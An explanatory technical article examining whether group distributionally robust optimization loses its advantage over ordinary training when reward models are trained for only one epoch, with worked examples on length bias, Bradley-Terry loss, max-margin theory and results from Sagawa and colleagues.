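# Does the overparameterization failure of group DRO arise in single-epoch reward model training?

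## What are group DRO and reward models, and why might one epoch matter?

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is a method of training machine-learning models on data divided into known groups. Ordinary training minimizes a model's average loss, where loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. Group DRO instead minimizes the average loss on the group where the model does worst. Researchers use it to discourage models from relying on shortcuts, which are rules that give the right answer for most examples but the wrong one for a minority.

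A reward model, usually a fine-tuned language model, gives a prompt and answer a numerical score meant to predict preference. Reward models also pick up shortcuts, so group DRO is an obvious remedy to try. But *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) found that group DRO lost most or all of its advantage in networks trained until they fitted all their data. Reward models usually train so briefly that they may never reach that state.

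### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mentions two other uses of reward models, filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

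The training data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled as better. The label may come from a human annotator, another language model, or an indirect signal such as the number of upvotes on a website.

To turn such labels into scores, developers borrow a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every item a hidden strength p, a positive number, and sets the probability that a judge picks item i over item j at p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, divide top and bottom by the exponential of r(i), and the probability becomes

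σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect. In a reward model, the score usually comes from a small linear layer on top of the language model's last internal state.

The Bradley-Terry loss on a pair of answers is −log σ(Δ), or equivalently log(1 + e^(−Δ)), where σ is the sigmoid function and Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. The loss is 0.693 when the model scores both answers the same, 0.127 when it scores the preferred answer higher by 2, and 2.127 when it scores the other answer higher by 2. The loss approaches zero as the preferred answer's lead grows, but never reaches it.

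### The length example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs. The better answer is longer in 900 of them and shorter in the other 100. A reward model that only counts words, and scores longer answers higher, ranks the 900 pairs correctly and the other 100 incorrectly. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate, is 0%. If the test data have the same mix, this failure can't be seen from the average alone.

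Real datasets are less lopsided than this invented one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer answer was preferred in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs in three preference datasets. The reward models trained on them relied on length much more than these figures suggest. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was between 0.55 and 0.72. The paper's explanation is that most pairs are hard to learn, so the score difference between their answers stays near zero, while a minority of easy pairs, in which the longer answer is preferred, dominates what the model learns. When the models were confidently wrong, they had nearly always favoured the longer answer.

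Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured the split between the groups in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained ordinary reward models on 30,000 pairs from a dataset of human preferences released by the AI company Anthropic, and divided the test pairs by whether the preferred answer was the longer one, as it was in 58% of them. A reward model built on the open language model Qwen2.5-7B was right on 80.72% of the pairs with a longer preferred answer and on 56.88% of the rest. One built on Gemma2-9B scored 80.86% and 47.63%, which is below chance on the smaller group. The overall accuracies, 70.14% for the Qwen model and 66.42% for the Gemma model, hide most of the gap between the groups.

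Reinforcement learning passes such a bias on to the language model trained with the reward model. In one setting that Singhal and colleagues studied, answering questions from web sources, reinforcement learning increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces), and 98% of the gain in reward came from the shift towards longer answers.

Length is an imperfect example because people often do want the more detailed answer, as Zhao and colleagues concede, so a reward model that favours length is not always mistaken. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of persistent reward model biases, therefore aims to stop wordiness alone from making a reward model prefer an incorrect answer, rather than to make the model indifferent to length. The study also cites earlier work in which attempts to remove length bias often overcorrected and hurt later performance.

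### Two training objectives

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It minimizes the average loss over the training data. When the data fall into groups, that average is a weighted sum of the group averages, with each group weighted by its share of the examples. For the 1,000 invented pairs, ERM minimizes

0.9 × (average loss on the large group) + 0.1 × (average loss on the small group).

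A large error on the small group costs little in this sum. Group DRO replaces the sum with a maximum. Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and L(g, θ) for the average loss on group g. The group DRO objective is then

minimize over θ the maximum over g of L(g, θ).

Someone has to define the groups beforehand. Sagawa and colleagues did so by crossing the correct label with the feature behind the suspected shortcut. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "never" are a misleading clue to contradiction, so contradictions without such words formed their own group. The model needs group labels only during training. The same approach applies to preference data. *TPO* (2026) attaches a group index to each preference pair and takes the worst case over groups. In the length example, comparing two word counts is enough to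 assign the index.

A model with a single parameter shows how much the solutions of ERM and group DRO can differ. Let the score of an answer be θ times its length in hundreds of words, and let the two answers in every pair differ by exactly 100 words. The score difference Δ is then θ in the large group and −θ in the small group. Under ERM, each of the 900 pairs in the large group pushes θ up a little, and each of the 100 pairs in the small group pushes it down a lot. The pushes cancel at θ = log 9, about 2.2, where the loss is 0.105 on the large group and 2.303 on the small one. Group DRO instead minimizes the larger of the two losses, which is smallest at θ = 0, where both equal 0.693 and length has no effect on the score.

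That solution is useless as a reward model because it scores every answer the same, but it does so only because length was the one feature available. A real language model has many other features it can use. Group DRO removes the incentive to rely on length when doing so hurts the small group.

### The online algorithm

Computing every group's average loss before each update would be far too slow on a large dataset, so Sagawa and colleagues gave an online algorithm that learns from one example at a time. It uses group weights q, which sum to one and set how much each group's loss counts at a given step. A weighted average of the group losses can never exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when all the weight is on that group. The largest group loss is therefore the maximum of the weighted average over all choices of q. The algorithm alternates between adjusting q to raise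 the weighted loss and adjusting the model parameters θ to lower it.

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group g, each with equal probability, and then draw an example from that group.
2. Compute the loss on the example and multiply the group's weight by exp(step size × loss).
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on θ, that is, move θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on this example, with the length of the step multiplied by the group's new weight.

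Here are two steps of it on the one-parameter model. θ starts at 2, close to where ERM would end, and both weights start at 0.5. The step sizes are 0.1 for the weights and 0.2 for θ, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to see.

If the first draw is a pair from the small group, the loss is 2.127, so the small group's weight becomes 0.5 × exp(0.2127) = 0.6185. Dividing both weights by their sum, 1.1185, gives 0.553 for the small group and 0.447 for the large one. The slope of the loss is 0.881, so θ falls by 0.2 × 0.553 × 0.881, to 1.903.

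The second draw is a pair from the large group. Its loss is only 0.139, so the group's weight barely grows, from 0.447 to 0.453 before renormalizing and 0.450 after. The small group's weight is now 0.550. The slope is −0.130, so θ rises by 0.2 × 0.450 × 0.130 ≈ 0.012, to 1.914. The first pair, from the small group, lowered θ by 0.097.

The small group is drawn as often as the large one, although it has a ninth as many pairs. The weights then shift the balance further, toward groups with higher losses. If the weights start equal, the ratio between two groups' weights is always the exponential of the step size times the difference in the total losses drawn from them so far. A group therefore gains weight through a long record of high losses, and a single bad example changes its weight very little. An earlier algorithm switched to the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues saw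 it become unstable in some settings.

Most implementations process a batch of examples at once. *CTC-DRO* (2025) gives one such version, which averages the loss for each group in the batch and then updates the group weights and the model parameters. It draws batches from the data as a whole, so it does not oversample the small group. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) restates the original algorithm with both updates multiplied by the number of groups. This compensates for drawing only one group at a time and is equivalent to changing the step sizes.

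The algorithm guarantees that after T steps, the average of the parameters visited has a worst-group loss within a margin of the best possible, and that this margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof requires a convex loss (roughly, a bowl-shaped one with no local minimum worse than the global minimum), which the one-parameter model has but neural networks do not. The guarantee applies to the loss on the distributions the algorithm samples from. When those are a fixed set of training examples, it covers the training loss but not the loss on new data.

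### Fitting the data, and how often the model sees it

The one-parameter model has to trade one group against the other, but a large neural network may not have to. A network is overparameterized if it has enough parameters to fit every training example, including mislabelled ones. Given enough training, such a network could keep the length shortcut for the 900 pairs and memorize the 100 exceptions. It would then reach vanishing training loss, meaning that the loss on every training example is close to zero. But it would still misrank new pairs with a shorter preferred answer, because it has not memorized those pairs and would apply the shortcut to them.

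The generalization gap, held-out loss minus training loss, measures overfitting. It is more useful when measured separately for each group, because the overall gap can be small while the small group's gap is very large. In the overparameterization failure, group DRO loses most or all of its advantage over ERM on held-out data once training loss has vanished.

How close a network comes to that state depends partly on how long it trains. Training length is usually measured in epochs. An epoch is a number of training draws equal to the size of the dataset, so with ordinary shuffling it is one pass over the data. Under group DRO, an epoch can differ from one pass, because drawing equally from groups of unequal size repeats the smaller group's examples sooner. The relevant measure is therefore passes per group, the average number of times a run draws each example in a given group.

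Sagawa and colleagues saw the failure after training for 20 to 300 epochs, depending on the dataset. Lambert says reward models are most commonly trained for one epoch to avoid overfitting, although Malik and colleagues found that more than one can help. In a single epoch, the model sees each preference pair once, so it can't have memorized a pair before its first update on it. The question is whether this keeps training loss far enough above zero, on the small group as well as on average, for group DRO to keep its advantage.

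## Why does group DRO fail when a network fits all its training data?

Group DRO differs from ERM only while lowering the worst group's loss requires different parameter changes from lowering the average loss. Once a network fits every training example, it no longer has to trade one group's loss against another's, so the same parameters minimize both objectives. Its performance on new examples then depends mostly on which of the many perfect fits gradient descent finds.

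### The vanishing-loss argument

The Bradley-Terry loss is never negative, and neither is the usual loss for classification. If a group makes up a share p of the data, the average loss is therefore at least p times that group's loss. Turned around, this gives

group's loss ≤ average loss / p.

In the length example, the small group holds 10% of the pairs, so if the average training loss is 0.001, the small group's loss is at most 0.01. As the average loss approaches zero, so does the worst-group loss, and the model nearly minimizes both objectives, whichever one it was trained on. A rarer group needs a lower average for the same limit, since an average of 0.001 allows a loss of up to 0.1 in a group with 1% of the data.

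ERM and group DRO both optimize only the training loss. Once that loss is near zero, almost all of a group's held-out loss is its generalization gap, which neither objective includes.

The group weights in the online algorithm also nearly stop changing, because they grow only in response to training losses. The model can then do badly on new data from a group without that group gaining any weight.

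### What happened in training runs to convergence

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks, each with a shortcut that fails for a small group. In Waterbirds, a dataset they assembled from existing photographs, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear against the matching background, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 images. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The third task uses MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Its smallest group, pairs where the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 examples.

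They fine-tuned ResNet50, a pretrained image network, on the two image tasks and BERT, a pretrained language model, on the sentences. With standard regularization and training to convergence, they obtained these accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Epochs | Average test, ERM / group DRO | Worst-group training, ERM / group DRO | Worst-group test, ERM / group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 300 | 97.3 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 76.9 |
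| CelebA | 50 | 94.8 / 94.7 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 41.1 / 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 20 | 82.5 / 82.0 | 99.9 / 99.0 | 65.7 / 66.4 |

The CelebA and MultiNLI rows fit the argument well. Both methods classify nearly every training example correctly, even in the worst group, and do equally badly on new examples from that group.

Waterbirds fits this explanation less well, because group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy there by 16.9 points, even though Sagawa and colleagues summarize their results as showing no improvement. The vanishing-loss argument doesn't rule this out. Both objectives score all perfect fits equally, but training under each can still lead to a different fit. A model can also reach perfect accuracy before its loss reaches zero, since it may get every example right by only a small margin and still have loss to reduce. The failure is therefore a strong tendency across these three experiments,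 with one large exception.

MultiNLI is the closest of the three to reward modelling, because it involves fine-tuning a pretrained language model on text. Twenty epochs is unusually long for such fine-tuning. Sagawa and colleagues note that developers normally use a small, fixed number of epochs because average test accuracy levels off quickly. Group DRO kept a large advantage in the paper's early-stopped runs.

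### Group weights matter early and not late

A small example shows how the advantage can fade as training goes on. Let a reward model score each answer as

a × quality + b × length,

where a and b are the weights it learns. In the large group, the preferred answer leads by 1 on both features, so the feature differences are (1, 1). In the small group it is better but shorter, and the differences are (1, −1). ERM on 990 large-group pairs and 10 small-group pairs then minimizes

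0.99 × log(1 + e^(−(a + b))) + 0.01 × log(1 + e^(−(a − b))).

Quality alone ranks every pair correctly, so the model has no need of length. But training starts at a = b = 0, where every pair has the same loss and the same slope, and the first gradient step is proportional to

0.99 × ½ × (1, 1) + 0.01 × ½ × (1, −1) = (0.50, 0.49).

The step points almost equally toward quality and length. At this stage, training has done little to separate the two, because they agree in 99% of the pairs.

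To follow the rest of training, write u = a + b for the preferred answer's lead in the large group and v = a − b for its lead in the small one. Let t be the number of steps times the step size. When the steps are small, u and v grow independently:

du/dt = 1.98 / (1 + e^u) and dv/dt = 0.02 / (1 + e^v).

The solutions satisfy u + e^u = 1 + 1.98t and v + e^v = 1 + 0.02t. For large t the exponentials dominate, so u is about ln(1.98t) and v is about ln(0.02t). The length weight b is half the difference between u and v, so it approaches half of ln 99, about 2.3. The quality weight a is half their sum, roughly ln t − 1.6, and grows without bound.

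| t | Quality weight a | Length weight b | Ratio a/b | Loss on the small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 0.688 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.39 | 1.07 | 0.646 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.24 | 1.35 | 0.374 |
| 1,000 | 5.24 | 2.35 | 2.23 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 7.58 | 2.31 | 3.29 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 9.90 | 2.30 | 4.30 | 0.0005 |

If the preferred answer in a new pair leads by 1 on quality and trails by 2 on length, the model ranks the pair correctly only if a is more than twice b, which happens at about t = 600. With equal group weights, however, the updates to b cancel from the start, so the length weight stays at zero and the model ranks the new pair correctly after one step. Group DRO applied to whole groups keeps the group weights equal, because they start equal and the two groups' losses then stay equal.

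But ERM catches up, and by t = 100,000 it errs only on pairs where the length gap is more than 4.3 times the quality gap. That threshold keeps rising. The length weight settles at ½ ln((1 − q)/q), where q is the small group's weight and 1 − q is the large group's. The quality weight grows without bound, so it eventually exceeds that limit whatever the group weights are.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved the general version in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Their theorem covers linear models on linearly separable data, which for preference pairs means that some choice of feature weights gives every preferred answer the higher score. Under gradient descent on a logistic loss such as Bradley-Terry, the vector of feature weights after t steps equals a fixed vector times log t, plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The fixed vector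 points in the direction with the largest margin, where the margin is the preferred answer's smallest lead on any training pair, relative to the size of the weights. In the example, that direction is (1, 0), which puts all the weight on quality and none on length, and the 2.3 is part of the remainder.

Training approaches this limit very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t, so the loss may have to become exponentially small before the direction is close to its limit. The theorem is also specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues point out that adaptive methods such as Adam, which is commonly used to train language models, have a different bias.

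In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analysed nearly the same two-feature problem, with one fully reliable feature and one partly reliable feature. They also found that the max-margin solution ignores the partly reliable feature, but that gradient descent takes a very long time to reach that solution. This slowness is one of two causes they give for ERM's reliance on shortcuts in tasks that should be easy. The other is the geometry of the data, which affects even the max-margin solution. They showed this by adding a colour-like feature to images of handwritten digits. The digits alone were enough to separate the training data perfectly, but the more strongly colour correlated with the label in training, the worse the max-margin classifier did when that correlation was reversed.

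### How a model can memorize the exceptions and keep the shortcut

Long training does no harm in the two-feature example, because ERM slowly approaches the right answer. A large network can instead fit each exception individually.

To represent this, each of the ten small-group pairs gets its own feature, such as an odd phrase that occurs in one answer and nowhere else. The feature difference is 1 in that pair and 0 in every other. Each of these ten features has weight c. The max-margin direction has the smallest sum of squared weights among all solutions that give every preferred answer a lead of at least 1.

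Using quality alone takes a = 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. Using length alone takes b = 1, which gives each small-group pair a lead of −1, so the pair's own feature needs a weight of 2 to raise the lead to 1. The sum is then 1 + 10 × 2² = 41. Because memorizing the small-group pairs adds so much to the sum, the solution that minimizes it has a quality weight of 0.98 and a length weight of only 0.02.

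The result changes if quality is hard to read from the text. Suppose the preferred answer leads by only 0.1 on the quality feature. Quality alone now needs a = 10 and costs 100, whereas length plus memorization still costs 41. The cheapest solution of all is a mixture, with a = 2.91, b = 0.71 and c = 1.42, at a cost of about 29. Each small-group training pair then has a lead of

0.29 − 0.71 + 1.42 = 1.

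A new pair with a shorter preferred answer lacks the memorized phrase, so its lead is 0.29 − 0.71 = −0.42 and the model ranks it incorrectly. The model fails on every such pair, even though all training pairs in both groups have the same lead, well above zero.

This calculation does not involve group weights. Raising the small group's weight makes the model fit those ten pairs sooner, but it does not change which solution has the smallest parameter norm. With 25 or more small-group pairs, however, memorizing them requires too large a norm, and the max-margin solution ranks new pairs of both kinds correctly.

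### Larger models and worse shortcuts

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found the same trade-off in a more general setting. They first varied model size. Instead of group DRO, they used reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a fixed number so that every group counts equally.

On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. As network width increased, training error fell to zero and worst-group test error rose above 60%, although average test error improved. On Waterbirds, the classifier used random combinations of features from a pretrained network. Its lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations and a worst-group training error of 17.7%. Versions large enough to reach zero training error had a worst-group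 test error of at least 42.4%. ERM models had poor worst-group error at every size, so the extra parameters removed the benefit of reweighting.

In simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority was large enough and the shortcut was informative enough compared with the feature that determines the label. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group too.

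The theorem explains why a small minority and a noisy core feature both matter. Each example has a core feature tied to the label, a shortcut feature, and many noise features that a linear model can use to correct its score on one training example without affecting the others. A model that relies on the shortcut must memorize the minority examples, which takes an amount of memorization proportional to their number, while a model that relies on the noisy core feature must memorize a constant fraction of all the examples. Relying on the shortcut therefore requires less memorization when the minority is small.

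The proof assumes an extreme imbalance, with at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example. It also assumes at least 100 minority examples, so the training set must have more than 200,000 examples, and the shortcut must be almost free of noise. Under these conditions, a model with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. A reweighted model without noise features can get below one quarter under similar conditions. The bound for the large model applies to the max-margin classifier, so for a model trained by gradient descent, it describes what happens as training continues indefinitely. The results on real images do not depend on reaching that limit, but the large models in those experiments did reach zero training error.

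Discarding majority examples worked where reweighting failed because it changes which solution is easiest to fit. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group test error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that the 2020 theory is about reweighted training, then turns to ERM. It proves that relying on a shortcut can lower test loss when the test data have the same mix as the training data. This is one reason average test accuracy is a poor measure of the problem.

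### Experiments on importance weighting

Reweighting by group is a form of importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by a fixed number to correct for a mismatch between the training data and the data of interest. Group DRO instead adjusts its weights during training, but Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights yields the group DRO solution. They also gave a counterexample for non-convex losses, so results on fixed weights are only indirect evidence about group DRO in neural networks.

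Byrd and Lipton (2019) ran the main experiments in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and weighted one class over the other by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the effect had disappeared for most weightings. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same class weights and differed only in their random seed. The 82% figure is slightly inflated because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine seeds, but the comparison still suggests that the class weights had little lasting effect.

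When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, the network fitted the wrong labels too, and the importance weights still made little difference. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the importance weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton's explanation is that the penalty, unlike dropout, stops the parameters from growing towards a max-margin solution.

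These results depend heavily on long training. The models began to converge long after they had reached perfect training accuracy. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, the share of test pairs that BERT classified as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to stabilize. Training for this task typically lasts three or four epochs, and a developer who stopped then would have seen a clear effect of the weights. The effect also faded with Adam in the image experiments, although the theorem of Soudry and colleagues does not cover Adam.

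Byrd and Lipton found, however, that weights still affected a residual network after 1,000 epochs unless they removed batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. The ResNet50 models in the group DRO experiments were also residual networks with batch normalization. Batch normalization might have contributed to the gain on Waterbirds, but it does not always preserve a gain, since the worst-group accuracies on CelebA were identical.

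Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with 500 epochs and three random seeds. By around epoch 230, networks trained with different class weights all classified about half of the test images as dogs. An L2 penalty again restored some of the weighting's effect when the classes were equally common in training, but it made no difference when one class was rarer, which is the usual reason for weighting. Vo could not explain the discrepancy but suspected it came from differences in the amount of training data.

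Both studies weighted classes and mostly measured how often the network predicted each class, not worst-group accuracy. They show that the influence of weights can fade, but not how quickly group DRO's advantage on a shortcut fades with it.

### What the theorems assume

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out what fixed weights do before the limit. For a linear model on separable data, they bounded the distance between the current direction of the parameters and the max-margin direction. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

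(log n + D + M) / (γ × log t),

where n is the number of examples, M limits how extreme the weights can be, γ is the largest achievable margin and t is the number of steps. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chosen weights are from an ideal set that emphasizes the hardest examples.

The weights affect the numerator but not the limit, so they can only change how quickly training reaches it. In the two-feature example, treating each group as one data point, the ideal weights are one half each, so D is zero for equal group weights and about 1.6 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01. For neural networks, Xu and colleagues showed that the margin approaches its maximum whatever the weights, if the network separates the data and the penalty on its parameters shrinks towards zero. Neither limit describes a short run, and Xu and colleagues' theory does not rule out that the choice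 of weights could improve performance on new data over a finite number of steps.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) is the only one of these theoretical papers that deals with group DRO directly. It defines a class of methods that repeatedly update a model on a weighted average of the training losses, with weights that may change at every step. The class includes importance weighting, group DRO and ERM itself.

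The proof is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss. Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights determine which combination is added, but the parameters always equal their starting values plus some combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, only one such set of parameters fits all the data, so every method in the class that drives training loss to zero must converge to it. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

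They extended the result to very wide neural networks with squared loss. For classification with the logistic loss, they proved that every method in the class makes a linear model converge to the max-margin direction, assuming each example's weight converges to a positive value. They could not extend this proof to wide networks without regularization, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation used in the proof is no longer accurate. With a small L2 penalty, a wide network still learns to make the same predictions as a max-margin model, except on examples close to the decision boundary. A penalty can make group DRO differ from ERM only if it is strong enough to raise training loss noticeably.

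One of Zhai and colleagues' main assumptions is that training runs long enough, without early stopping. But they don't consider early stopping a general fix, because benchmark studies on realistic tasks found that methods of this kind rarely beat ERM significantly even with it.

All of these equivalence results also assume that the model can fit the training data. When it cannot, the weights still affect the solution however long training lasts. Xu and colleagues proved this for linear models, where the part of the data that no linear rule can separate has a single best solution that depends on the weights. In the model that scores answers by length alone, for example, ERM and equal group weights take the parameter to different values, and more training does not bring them together. In Vo's experiments on points arranged in two interlocking half-moons, the weights still affected a linear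 classifier after 10,000 epochs because it could not separate the half-moons, but they no longer affected a small neural network that could.

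## What did group DRO do when training stopped after one or a few epochs?

The equivalence results for group DRO and ERM apply to training that continues until the loss is close to zero. The 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues that reported the overparameterization failure also includes much shorter runs. Its appendix lists one epoch for the ResNet50 models on Waterbirds and CelebA, and three epochs for BERT on MultiNLI. Group DRO did well in all of these runs, so training for a single epoch was one of the published remedies for the failure.

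Apart from their length, these runs had the same settings as the runs to convergence. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Epochs | Average training, ERM / group DRO | Worst-group training, ERM / group DRO | Average test, ERM / group DRO | Worst-group test, ERM / group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1 | 86.2 / 80.1 | 7.1 / 74.2 | 93.8 / 93.2 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 1 | 91.3 / 87.5 | 14.2 / 85.1 | 94.6 / 91.8 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
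| MultiNLI | 3 | 91.5 / 86.1 | 78.6 / 83.3 | 82.8 / 81.4 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was higher by 79.3, 63.3 and 11.7 points, and its average test accuracy was lower by at most 2.8 points. BERT's developers recommended training for three epochs, so stopping early on the text task was standard practice. It was also the only fix that worked on that task, because stronger L2 penalties did not help BERT.

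Group DRO's leads over ERM on the image tasks are partly due to ERM getting worse. Stopping after one epoch instead of training to convergence lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy by 53.3 points on Waterbirds and 16.1 on CelebA, while raising group DRO's by 9.1 and 47.2 points. On MultiNLI, a text task, ERM barely changed and group DRO gained 11.3 points. Group DRO's lead there is therefore the easiest to interpret, though it is the smallest of the three.

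### Why one epoch of ERM did so badly on images

On Waterbirds, the ERM model's scores are close to those of a classifier that uses only the background. The ERM model averaged 93.8% and scored 6.7% on waterbirds on land, where the background classifier would average 95% and score 0%. The averages are comparable because Sagawa and colleagues weighted the test groups by their shares of the training data.

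One epoch of Waterbirds is only 38 updates, with 4,795 images in batches of 128. An average ERM batch contains one or two waterbirds on land, and the background matches the label in about 122 of its 128 images. Relying on the background therefore lowers the loss almost as reliably as recognizing the bird, much as relying on length did early in the two-feature example. Background may also be easier to learn than the shape of a bird. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) says that networks trained with ERM generally tend to prefer simple features, such as background textures, over more complex ones that matter for the task.

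As training continues, the exceptions make up a growing share of the remaining loss, which is probably how ERM reached 60.0% worst-group accuracy after 300 epochs.

Group DRO samples every group equally often, so about 32 images in each batch are waterbirds on land. Only 56 such images are available, so each is repeated about 21 times in the single epoch. Each kind of bird then appears equally often on land and on water, so the background alone gives no information about the label. Group DRO reached 86.0% on the worst group after 38 updates, so the pretrained network must already have had features that distinguish the birds. ERM started with the same features, but its training objective did little to favor them over the background.

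CelebA has many more images, so one epoch is about 1,270 updates. But an ERM batch contains only one blond man on average, compared with about 32 when all groups are sampled equally.

Sagawa and colleagues describe early stopping as a form of regularization because it keeps a model from fitting its data perfectly. On the image tasks, that description suits group DRO better than ERM, because ERM training stopped before the model had learned much about the worst group. They also caution that early stopping is hard to study rigorously, since the group losses have not settled when training ends.

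### What the training accuracies measure

Sagawa and colleagues explain the early-stopped results by noting that, on the training set, ERM gives up worst-group accuracy for higher average accuracy, while group DRO does the reverse.

But the image models' training accuracies look odd because they are lower than the test accuracies. The ERM model for Waterbirds scored 86.2% in training and 93.8% on test images, and the one for CelebA scored 91.3% and 94.6%. A finished model should do at least as well on images it has trained on as on new ones. Dropout and data augmentation often push training accuracy below test accuracy, but the runs used neither.

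Sagawa and colleagues do not say how they measured training accuracy. They most likely kept a running tally, scoring each batch as it came up during the epoch, which would include the first few batches, when the model had hardly learned anything. On Waterbirds, an accuracy of 50% on the first six or seven batches and 93.8% on the rest would give the reported 86.2%.

If this is right, the program scored each image in the one-epoch ERM runs before the model had trained on it. The training accuracy would then be a kind of held-out accuracy, averaged over the epoch as the model improved. It would not measure how closely the finished model fitted its training data, so a low value is weak evidence that one epoch leaves the data unfitted. Training accuracy under group DRO would be harder to interpret, because most draws from the smallest group are repeats.

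The MultiNLI figures are more informative about fit, because ERM has seen every example twice before the third epoch begins. By then it had started to overfit. Its average accuracy was 91.5% in training and 82.8% on the test set, and its worst-group accuracy was 78.6% in training and 66.0% on the test set. Group DRO still had a large advantage, so a moderate generalization gap does not by itself cause the overparameterization failure.

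Better training accuracy explains less than half of group DRO's advantage over ERM on the test set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.7 points higher than ERM's in training and 11.7 points higher on the test set. The other 7.0 points come from a smaller drop between training and test, which was 5.6 points for group DRO and 12.6 for ERM. This split is approximate because the worst group in training may not be the worst group in testing. Still, it suggests that group DRO changed what BERT learned about the small groups, as well as how many of their training examples BERT got right.

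### Equal sampling and changing weights

Equal draws remove much of the incentive to use a shortcut even if the group weights never change. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with an upweighting baseline, which draws from each group with equal probability and then trains on the ordinary loss. They tried several L2 penalties for each method and kept the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. This also makes the comparison fairer to ERM, which no longer has to stop after one epoch on the image tasks. The worst-group test accuracies, in percent, were:

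| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the image tasks, upweighting, which shows the model small groups more often, achieved more than 85% of group DRO's gain over ERM. Group DRO's changing weights added only a few points, and some of that may come from an adjustment for group size that only the group DRO models could use.

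On MultiNLI the result was the opposite, with upweighting doing no better than ERM and group DRO beating upweighting by 12.9 points. The standard deviation due to test set size is about 1.5 points for each method, so the chance selection of test examples cannot explain this lead, but these figures do not cover variation between training runs. Sagawa and colleagues published an example command for MultiNLI with their code. It runs group DRO for three epochs with group reweighting turned on, consistent with their algorithm, which samples groups equally. With that setting, group DRO differs from upweighting mainly in that its weights respond to the losses.

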